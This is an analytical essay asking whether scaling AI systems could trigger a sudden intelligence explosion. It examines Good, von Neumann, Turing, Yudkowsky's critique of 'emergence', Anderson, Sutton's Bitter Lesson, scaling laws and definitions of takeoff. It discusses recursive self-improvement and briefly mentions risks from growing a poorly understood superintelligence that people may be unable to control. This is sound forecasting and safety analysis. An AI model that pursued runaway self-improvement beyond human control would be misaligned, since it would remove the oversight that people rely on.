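# Can scaling up AI systems cause a sudden intelligence explosion, and is there a causal account of how?

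## The claim of a sudden intelligence explosion and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems contribute so much to AI research that years of progress take months or less. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, uses much the same definition. The idea predates the technology and comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War.

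Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast in *Technological Singularity* and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway".

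The word "unquestionably" assumes that the step will repeat. The first system has to build a second and the second a third, and each has to be better at building as well as better in general. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds this requirement implicit in Good. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named an assumption that would support the repetition, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, along with several dozen rival definitions. Good's paper contains no argument for an assumption that strong.

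Good also thought people would have to understand what they were building. The paper opens by stating that designers will need to know more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, and much of the rest is a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. But two of Good's remarks suggest that less understanding might be enough. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, as a child does. If its designers chose the parameters correctly, they might not need to know in detail how meaning works, because the network would largely handle it. Good also guessed that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough to make it ultraintelligent.

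### The scaling version

The modern scaling version of the argument keeps those two remarks and drops the need for understanding. It has four premises:

1. More scale and complexity yield more intelligence, without anyone understanding why.
2. The gains can arrive suddenly.
3. Past some level of ability, each AI system improves its successor by enough to keep progress accelerating.
4. No other input, such as computing power, data or time for experiments, chokes the loop.

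If all four hold, a company that simply keeps building larger systems could set off an intelligence explosion, possibly with little warning.

Premises 1 and 2 are about what happens when people make AI systems bigger, and premises 3 and 4 are about what happens once those systems do research. Either pair could hold without the other, though they are easily conflated. Abilities might improve smoothly with scale while the feedback from AI to AI research is very strong. An explosion would still follow, but people tracking the trend could foresee it. Or a larger model might show an unexpected new ability but contribute little to the design of the next model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, likewise lists scaling and recursive improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence, while noting that both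 may operate at once.

### What would count as a causal account

The claim of a sudden intelligence explosion could be true even if nobody has a mechanism that supports it, and having a mechanism wouldn't prove it true. Ships' surgeons, for example, knew that lemons cured scurvy long before chemists isolated vitamin C, and an economist can write down every equation of a feedback loop and still be wrong about the world because one of the numbers in the equations is too high.

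In this report, a causal account is an explanation that names the steps from inputs to outcome in enough detail to predict what would change if someone altered one of them. For example, an old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other when it warms, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a contact and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. As the room warms, the strip bends back and opens the circuit, and the boiler stops. Anyone who knows this can predict that moving the contact will change the temperature at which the room settles, and that a strip made from a single metal will not switch the boiler.

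"It regulates itself" is also true of the thermostat, but we can't use that description to predict what moving the contact would do or to explain why a broken thermostat doesn't work.

"Emergence", the appearance in a whole of a property its parts lack, is a phrase of the second kind when it is used alone. No single part of the thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the whole device does, so temperature control "emerges". The explanation still comes entirely from the strip and the contact. A causal account of an intelligence explosion would need equivalents of these parts: how much a given increase in computation improves a model, how much that improvement speeds up research, how much that research improves the next model, and how long each cycle takes. It would also have to let us work out, for example, what happens if the supply of chips stops growing.

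### How people build these systems, and what "scale" means

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is in effect a very long formula containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers train the model on text split into words and fragments of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the lower the probability it gave to the one that came next, the larger its error. The training program uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process over trillions of fragments. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a checker scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make successful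 attempts more likely. This works best in fields like coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, and is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

No one writes in the rules of grammar or the facts of geography. The developers wrote the training procedure and understand it completely, but they understand what it produces far less well. This is the sense in which intelligence arrives "without anyone understanding why" in premise 1.

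Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into training or running such a system. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. By their conservative figure, algorithmic efficiency also improved around threefold a year over the same period, so the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell to about a third each year. These efficiency gains are not scale, because they come from better methods that people find, increasingly with help from AI. This distinction matters for whether scaling *alone* could produce an explosion.

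Complexity refers to how many interacting parts a system has and how long a description of them has to be. A fist-sized salt crystal has vastly more atoms than a grain of table salt, but the same short description of the repeating pattern covers both, so a larger system is not always more complex. Whether a larger neural network is more complex is less clear. A developer can double the number of layers by changing one number in a program, which makes the design hardly more complex, but training then fills the new layers with values that may or may not have much structure.

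### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term very broadly, as this report does, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does everything, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In this sense it is already under way, given that Anthropic reported AI completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, a figure GovAI cite.

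Other people mean much more by "recursive self-improvement". Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, complain that some writers apply the term to any feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep raising the percentage growth rate, or for AI that improves with no human involvement. In a paper with seven other economists, they gave up using it as a technical term and asked instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". That seems wise, because evidence that AI now helps write its successor's code shows recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, but doesn't show that an explosion will follow.

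Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Under a test that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, quoted by Cunningham, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times today's rate. So a person can reject a sudden takeoff and still expect a faster economic transformation than any in history.

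"Explosion" has a similar range of meanings. Some of the mathematical literature reserves the most dramatic terms for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which hardly anyone expects of a real quantity. The definition at the start of this section does not require infinite growth, so an AI research programme running at ten times its former speed would count as an intelligence explosion.

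### Two measures of capability

Claims about acceleration need something to measure, and two measures come up again and again.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single number for each model. The research group Epoch AI publishes the index, using a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets an arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared.

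A model with a higher overall score can still be worse at some kinds of work, and a high score doesn't mean a model can do a job. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found the order reversed on software engineering. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

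The other measure is METR's time horizon: the human working time of tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR record how long they take. An AI system attempts the same tasks, and METR fit a curve to its successes and failures, which in simplified form is

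$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

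This measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The measure also depends on having hard enough tasks, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it then had. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

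*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a more basic limit of time horizons. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean that the system does the kinds of task in the test with perfect reliability. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or coming up with new ideas.

### The main parties

By 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about AI designed for "recursive self-improvement", and he holds that such a system could improve itself very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The two argued about how to forecast such things as well as about AI. Hanson also thought very rapid change was possible, and suggested in the same year that the world economy, which doubles about every 15 years, could come to double in somewhere between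 a week and a month. They disagreed largely over whether one small team or one machine could get far ahead of everyone else. Christiano expects rapid change too, but as a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm.

A growing group of economists, including Philippe Aghion, Charles Jones, Anton Korinek and Tom Davidson, model the feedback loop with equations to find the conditions under which it outpaces diminishing returns to research. Among the sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" to which societies will have time to adapt. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower objection that bears on premise 3. He argues that sustained growth at an ever-rising rate is a strong assumption, which its proponents must justify.

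## Whether complexity can explain intelligence

The first premise of the scaling argument is related to the older idea that intelligence simply appears once a system is complex enough. The two classic statements of that idea date from around 1950, and both are more careful than later versions.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In a December 1949 lecture, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described a puzzle about the complexity of machines that build other machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. This seems necessary, because a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for assembling it. Each generation of machines should therefore be simpler than the last. But living things copy themselves, and over evolutionary time their descendants have become far more complicated.

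Von Neumann proposed that a machine below some minimum complexity can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that minimum, a machine can build its equals or superiors, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that a machine made from a dozen or two kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the minimum, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

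He also had a design. Machine $A$ is a general constructor: give it a tape describing any machine $X$, and it builds $X$ from loose parts floating around it, using up the tape as it goes. Machine $B$ turns one tape into two identical tapes. Machine $C$ is a controller, which has $B$ duplicate the tape, has $A$ build $X$ from one of the duplicates, then ties the other duplicate to the new machine and cuts the pair loose. Write $\varphi(X)$ for the tape that describes $X$. If $X$ is the trio itself, the offspring is the same as the parent:

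$$(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;(A+B+C)+\varphi(A+B+C)$$

None of the three machines can reproduce alone. If the tape also describes an extra device $D$, the offspring will carry a $D$ that the parent lacked. A random change to the part of the tape that describes $D$ produces an altered device, which later generations inherit. A random change to $A$, $B$ or $C$ usually prevents further reproduction.

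This is a proper mechanism, and it depends on more than the number of parts. A machine with ten million parts but no controller will build nothing. The design also contains no procedure for finding a better $D$, only random changes that something else would have to sort, so crossing the threshold allows complexity to grow but doesn't cause it to.

The word "complexity" is also ambiguous. Von Neumann used "complication" to mean how involved an object's purposive operations are, so the most complex objects are those that can do the most difficult things. On that definition, "a complex enough system can do difficult things" is true by definition and explains nothing. If complexity instead means the number of interacting parts, or the length of the description they need, the statement is a factual claim and might well be false. Von Neumann warned that his claim could not "get out of the realm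 of vague statement" until someone defined complication correctly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later proposed a measure called generation rank and proved that rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases and that a threshold exists. But generation rank measures the capacity to reproduce, which bacteria have in abundance without being intelligent.

### Turing's supercritical mind

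In the paper that introduced the imitation game (now better known as the Turing test), Turing (1950) compared ideas entering a mind to neutrons entering an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. He was replying to Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. A machine given an idea might respond and then fall quiet, as the disturbance from a single neutron dies away in a small pile. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive. In a few "supercritical" minds, one idea can lead to a whole theory. He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?"

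Turing didn't answer the question, and he put the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than convincing arguments. Unlike von Neumann's lecture, the passage contains a well-defined quantity, the number of ideas each idea provokes, with an obvious critical value of one. Physicists can explain why the size of an atomic pile matters, but Turing gave no reason to think that each idea provokes more ideas in a bigger mind.

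Turing's own plan for a thinking machine did not depend on size either. He expected about $10^9$ binary digits of storage to be enough for the imitation game, half of what he allowed for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and thought faster machines were probably unnecessary. He considered the problem "mainly one of programming". He proposed writing a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment, and remarked that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. This is fairly close to how developers train AI systems today. Turing could at least describe the teaching process he was relying on, and he expected to be ignorant only of its results.

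### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes people who cite complexity without describing the process. In *Say Not "Complexity"* he recalls asking a future colleague, Marcello, how an AI might figure out a Rubik's Cube on its own. Marcello began to answer that the AI would need complexity to do one thing and complexity to do another. Yudkowsky told him that the word "doesn't concentrate your probability mass".

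The probabilities we assign to the possible outcomes must add up to one, so an explanation that makes some outcomes more likely must make others less likely. If the explanation is that the AI searches for short sequences of moves that swap two pieces and leave the rest alone, we expect certain intermediate steps and would be surprised not to find them. The explanation that the AI has enough complexity is equally compatible with an AI that solves the cube by algebra, one that solves it by blind trial and one that never solves it.

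Yudkowsky objects to only some uses of the word "complexity". Mathematicians have exact definitions, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. He describes the mistake as attributing something mysterious to a "non-controlling" cause, one with no equivalent of the thermostat's movable contact.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about "emergence" in a 2007 essay, where he proposed replacing "emergent" with "magical" to see whether the sentence predicts any less. "Intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "intelligence is a magical product of neurons firing", and we know as much about brains as before. He accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. He and Marcello later adopted "magic" as their label for any step they couldn't explain, because it reminded them that they had work left to do.

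### The test on three cases

"Ice is an emergent property of water molecules" fails the test, because replacing "emergent" with "magical" would explain just as much. Physicists can explain freezing in much more detail. As water cools, its molecules move more slowly, and at 0°C (at ordinary pressure) the attraction between neighbours begins to hold them in a fixed lattice. Salt doesn't fit into the lattice, so salt water has to get colder before it freezes. Water also takes up more space as a lattice than as a liquid, so ice floats and pipes burst. None of these predictions depends on the word "emergent". Freezing requires a great many molecules, but past a certain point the quantity that matters is temperature, and adding more molecules has no effect. A lake and a puddle, for example, freeze at the same temperature.

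A program made of a billion random binary digits is almost certainly about as complex, by Kolmogorov's measure, as a program of that length can be. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ digits but fewer than $2^{n-9}$ possible descriptions that are at least ten digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even that much. If complexity by itself produced intelligence, this program should be highly intelligent, but it will almost certainly crash, loop or print nonsense. Turing likewise observed that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do something we can't make sense of.

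A commenter on *The Reality of Emergence*, a defence of the concept on the forum LessWrong, describes how people confuse two claims about consciousness. One is that *some* arrangement of a hundred billion neurons is conscious, which is true, since human brains exist. The other is that *most* arrangements are, so that anyone who simulates enough randomly connected neurons will get a mind. The same distinction applies to intelligence. Knowing that some arrangement is intelligent gives an engineer almost no help. Everything we know about random programs counts against the claim that most are, which would make AI purely a matter of size. Another commenter doubted that anyone believes this second claim. Perhaps few researchers do, but in 2008 Yudkowsky reported that half of his interviewers asked whether the Internet would become intelligent when it grew complex enough.

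Trained neural networks are a less clear case. "Grammar is an emergent ability of large networks" fails the test like the others, but we can partly explain how networks learn grammar. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors in predicting text, and a network that tracks grammar makes fewer errors. We can therefore predict that an equally large network, trained for equally long on text with the words shuffled at random, will not learn grammar. The original network also knows no grammar before training, even though it has just as many parts and its random parameters take at least as long to describe. So the number of parts is certainly not sufficient. It may still matter a great deal, because a tiny network has little room to store the patterns in the text. This mechanism is real, but too coarse to predict by itself how large a network must be before it can prove theorems or design experiments.

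### Building what nobody understands

The success of trained networks is awkward for Yudkowsky in another way. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, listed five proposals for building AI without understanding intelligence:

- buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural network on it;
- wait for the Internet to become complex enough;
- load a computer with a vast number of common-sense facts;
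- scan a human brain and duplicate it part by part;
- evolve an AI with enormous amounts of computation.

He conceded that duplicating the brain and evolving an AI would both work eventually, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he objected to the reasoning. Someone's ignorance of how a network solves a problem is a fact about that person, and it cannot be what makes the network good at solving it.

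That seems right, but it doesn't follow that people must understand a thing before they can build it. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, pointed out that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform the alternatives. Hanson replied at the time that some systems may just be "a mass of details", in which case there might be no compact insight into intelligence to wait for. Yudkowsky conceded two of the proposals, but not the one that most resembles what AI companies went on to do, which was to run a neural network on a supercomputer. His case against complexity as an *explanation* still holds, but it was a poor guide to which methods would work.

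### Anderson and "more is different"

Physicists have a much better version of the idea that quantity can turn into quality. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that we could start from those laws and "reconstruct the universe". He argued that large collections of particles have properties of their own, and that understanding those properties takes research as fundamental as any in particle physics.

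Anderson's simplest example is ammonia. The molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom on one side of a triangle of three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to leak through the triangle to the other side, and it does so about 30 billion times a second, so over any longer period it spends equal time on each side on average. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. In phosphorus trifluoride, where much heavier fluorine atoms replace the hydrogens, nobody had observed flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule from a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never turns into its mirror image. Many crystals are similarly lopsided, and a whole crystal would take longer than the age of the universe to reverse itself unaided. The laws of physics are the same for both sides, but large objects get stuck on one. He calls this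 broken symmetry.

Here adding more matter does produce a new kind of behaviour, and the account easily passes Yudkowsky's test. People can measure a rate that falls as the atoms get heavier, and quantum theory explains why.

Anderson's other main example, superconductivity, gives some support to both sides. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain this loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold materials 30 years before anyone managed to explain it. People can therefore know all the rules that govern the parts and still fail to foresee what the whole will do, which weakens the argument that developers can't be surprised by a network because they wrote the training program. But calling superconductivity emergent during those 30 years would not have told anyone which metals had the property or how cold they needed to be. If large systems are often surprising, that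 is a reason to be less confident in general, but it isn't evidence for a particular surprise, such as an AI that can redesign itself. Anderson himself allowed that there might be "no useful parallel" between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture.

### Emergence as a claim about levels

On LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, defenders of the word "emergence" mostly say that he expected too much of it. *The Reality of Emergence* compares it with "recursive". Knowing that a sorting algorithm is recursive, meaning that it works by applying itself to smaller pieces of the problem, isn't enough to write the algorithm, but it rules out every algorithm that isn't recursive. Similarly, "consciousness is an emergent property of the brain" implies that single neurons are not even slightly conscious, and evidence could in principle refute it.

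This is a fair point, but a limited one. The commenter who separated "some" from "most" also noted that, on this definition, even the distance between two oranges is emergent, since neither orange has it alone. A participant in *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, another LessWrong discussion, was about right in saying that the word "emergent" narrows the question by naming what a property emerges from, but is nowhere near a complete answer. Saying that intelligence emerges from the network gives us a reason to study how the parameters work together, but no way to predict whether a network ten times larger will be more intelligent.

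*Emergence Spirals*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, makes a better case for explanations above the level of the parts. Eyes have evolved independently more than 20 times, from different tissues, but they all form a picture of the surroundings. A description of the cells alone would miss this similarity. But natural selection explains why eyes keep appearing, since animals that see well leave more offspring.

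The philosophers Franklin and Robertson set a stricter standard for emergence, which requires both novelty and "screening off". A higher level screens off a lower one when, once we know the higher-level facts, the lower-level details add nothing to our predictions. For example, to predict whether a tyre will burst, we need to know the air pressure but not the path of each molecule.

### What evidence an emergence claim needs

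Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) apply a similar standard to AI in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They argue that a system shows emergence when its parts organise themselves so that a much shorter description still predicts what it does, as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. Researchers often call an ability emergent because it seems to appear suddenly in larger models, or because nobody trained for it, but Krakauer and colleagues argue that neither of these is what makes something emergent.

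Some researchers distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts interact to produce complex structure, as water molecules do when they form ice. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system such as a brain, an economy or a language model extracts structure from a complex environment, and its parts are individually adjusted in the process. A language model's abilities may therefore depend heavily on the structure already in its training text, which an explanation based only on the network's complexity leaves out. Sudden improvement is also weak evidence of emergence, because an ordinary program may do nothing useful until its author adds the final loop.

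The comparison with freezing also fails because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines parameters and text, both of which have a lot of internal structure.

For knowledge-in systems, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network, such as a new organisation that appears with scale, or a compressed representation that the network uses to solve problems and can apply to new ones. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. But another study found something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the representation causes the network's outputs weak. They see more promise in a study in which a network's error fell sharply as it acquired an internal structure for syntax.

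They also separate capability from intelligence, a term they reserve for solving many problems with little effort by using a few reusable ideas. A calculator is capable without being intelligent, and they think language models have shown emergent capability at best. The distinction has limited relevance to an intelligence explosion, because a system that did excellent AI research by brute force would still speed up AI research if people could afford to run it.

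### What has to be added to "complexity"

The explanation of why water freezes includes a quantity, a threshold and a mechanism, all of which are missing from the claim that a system becomes intelligent once it is "complex enough". People must be able to measure the quantity before they know the outcome. Otherwise, whenever a large system fails to become intelligent, someone can say it wasn't complex enough yet. If the claim is that intelligence *appears* at some point rather than just growing, it also needs a threshold value of that quantity. The mechanism has to explain why crossing the threshold changes what the system does, and what would prevent that change.

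Von Neumann described a mechanism for reproduction and guessed at the threshold, but he had not settled on a quantity. Turing proposed both a quantity and a threshold without giving a mechanism that connects them to the size of a machine. Training computation is a reasonable candidate for the quantity in modern AI, because developers can measure it without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. They still need to show how more computation produces the abilities that AI research requires, and whether those abilities appear at a threshold.

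## Scaling up versus working from understood principles

Developers chose training computation as the quantity to increase because increasing it had worked before and because they could fit a curve to the results, not because of a theory of intelligence.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument from that record is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

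Sutton describes a similar sequence in several fields. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps in the short run and is personally satisfying, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

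Sutton's argument supports a weaker claim than "bigger is smarter". He compares methods on the assumption that computation will keep getting cheaper, and search and learning are the only ones that seem to him to keep improving however much computation people add. People also had to invent the particular forms of search and learning that outperformed other methods. Sutton still wants designers to think, but he wants them to build in only the methods that can discover the contents of minds, rather than the contents themselves, which he considers endlessly complex.

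Premise 1 of the scaling argument is fairly plausible if it means that people don't need to understand what a system has learned, but much harder to defend if it means that they don't need good ideas about learning.

### The scaling law

For language models, researchers can write down the benefit of extra computation as a formula:

$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

$L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next fragment of text, and $C$ is the computation used to train it. $E$ is the irreducible error, which remains however large $C$ gets because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers choose $k$ and $\alpha$ to fit their measurements. The formula assumes that developers divide extra computation sensibly between parameters and data. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, developers should increase both at the same rate, so with ten times the computation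 they would train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as much text.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small models and, taking $E$ as 1.9, found an exponent $\alpha$ of 0.093. Suppose one such model has an error of 4.4, which is 2.5 above the floor. With ten times the computation, the part above the floor shrinks to

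$$2.5 \times 10^{-0.093} \approx 2.5 \times 0.81 \approx 2.02$$

and the total error falls to 3.92. That is a fall of 19 per cent in the part that computation can reduce, and 11 per cent overall. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, so in more familiar terms the typical probability rises from about 1.2 per cent to 2.0 per cent. The next tenfold increase takes off 0.39 instead of 0.48, and the one after that 0.31. Halving the reducible part takes about 1,700 times the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found a larger exponent, 0.154, which gives a 30 per cent fall for each tenfold increase and a halving for about 90 times the computation.

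These returns diminish steeply but predictably, which matters a lot to a company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run. But a scaling law is only a regularity. It doesn't explain why the error follows this particular curve, so it can't be used to work out what happens when conditions change. The exponent can also change with the conditions. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the larger value came from different text and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into fragments).

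Researchers have also misread the curve. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, who published the first widely used scaling laws for language models, recommended increasing data more slowly than parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this two years later. Others then traced the mistake to the small size of the models in the original experiments, uncounted parameters, and a detail of the training schedule. An explanation of why the law holds would have given researchers a better chance of catching the mistake before training much larger models.

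The formula also has no term for proving theorems or designing experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that better training data may raise a model's scores on practical tests without much changing its error in predicting text. Researchers have proposed theories of why particular skills appear at particular scales, but these are additions to the scaling law. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but they note cases in which the simple ones break down.

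### Understanding first

In 2008, Yudkowsky dismissed the plan of running a neural network on a supercomputer and hoping for the best. Many people at the time would have thought the obvious alternative was to find out how intelligence works and then build it. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* that this would take a very long time. They were replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected technological progress to keep accelerating, so that 20,000 years' worth would happen in the twenty-first century.

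AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks Allen's argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in that detail by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require neuroscience to speed up enormously.

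Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the "complexity brake". The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Even a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough, because people would also have to know how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* includes an exception to the brake for rare, unexpected insights that change the course of a science.

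The brake may well slow neuroscience, but it limits AI only if AI depends on progress in neuroscience. Developers took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, building from scratch, with a training procedure that doesn't require anyone to understand a brain. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026, AI systems had found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and discovered nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

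Allen and Greaves's deadline is still 19 years away, and a system can do all of this and still fail at ordinary office work. But neither they nor Yudkowsky expected training larger networks to produce anything like these abilities, which are the best evidence for premise 1.

### Grown, not designed

Yudkowsky's description of AI now fits this history. He and Nate Soares write in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that recent progress came from finding ways to "grow" AIs, after attempts to understand intelligence had stagnated for years. They compare the field to alchemy, in which people could get results long before anyone had the theory behind chemistry.

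They still think that intelligence is understandable in principle. People once said that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and claims like that have usually been wrong. Humans went from making stone handaxes to designing nuclear reactors without evolving a special brain region for reactor design, so there must be some general pattern that works across all these tasks. People already understand parts of it. For instance, mathematicians can say exactly what makes one hypothesis simpler than another and how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis.

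I think the handaxe argument is good evidence for a general way of learning, but it shows much less about what a brain has learned. A short learning procedure could fill a brain or a network with an enormous tangle of particular tricks. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this could be true of ChatGPT, and that the machinery behind a single behaviour might be spread across a thousand places, with no complete short description. Sutton's view is similar, but they disagree about what to do. Sutton advises researchers to stop looking for simple accounts of what minds contain, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be extremely unwise to scale up something so poorly understood until it is superintelligent. Their objection is about safety, and it assumes that growing a superintelligence might work.

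Sutton cites Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Kasparov, as a victory for brute computation, while Yudkowsky and Soares cite it as an AI whose every principle people understand, since programmers wrote it by hand. Both descriptions are correct, so a system can depend on great scale and still be fully understood.

### How much of the progress was scale

If scaling alone were enough, we'd expect most progress to have come from larger budgets rather than better methods. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in "effective compute" (computation adjusted for how well people use it) into three yearly factors: 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending on it, and threefold from more efficient algorithms. Their product is about 11, which they round down to 10. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, better algorithms account for about 45 per cent of the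 growth and scale for the other 55.

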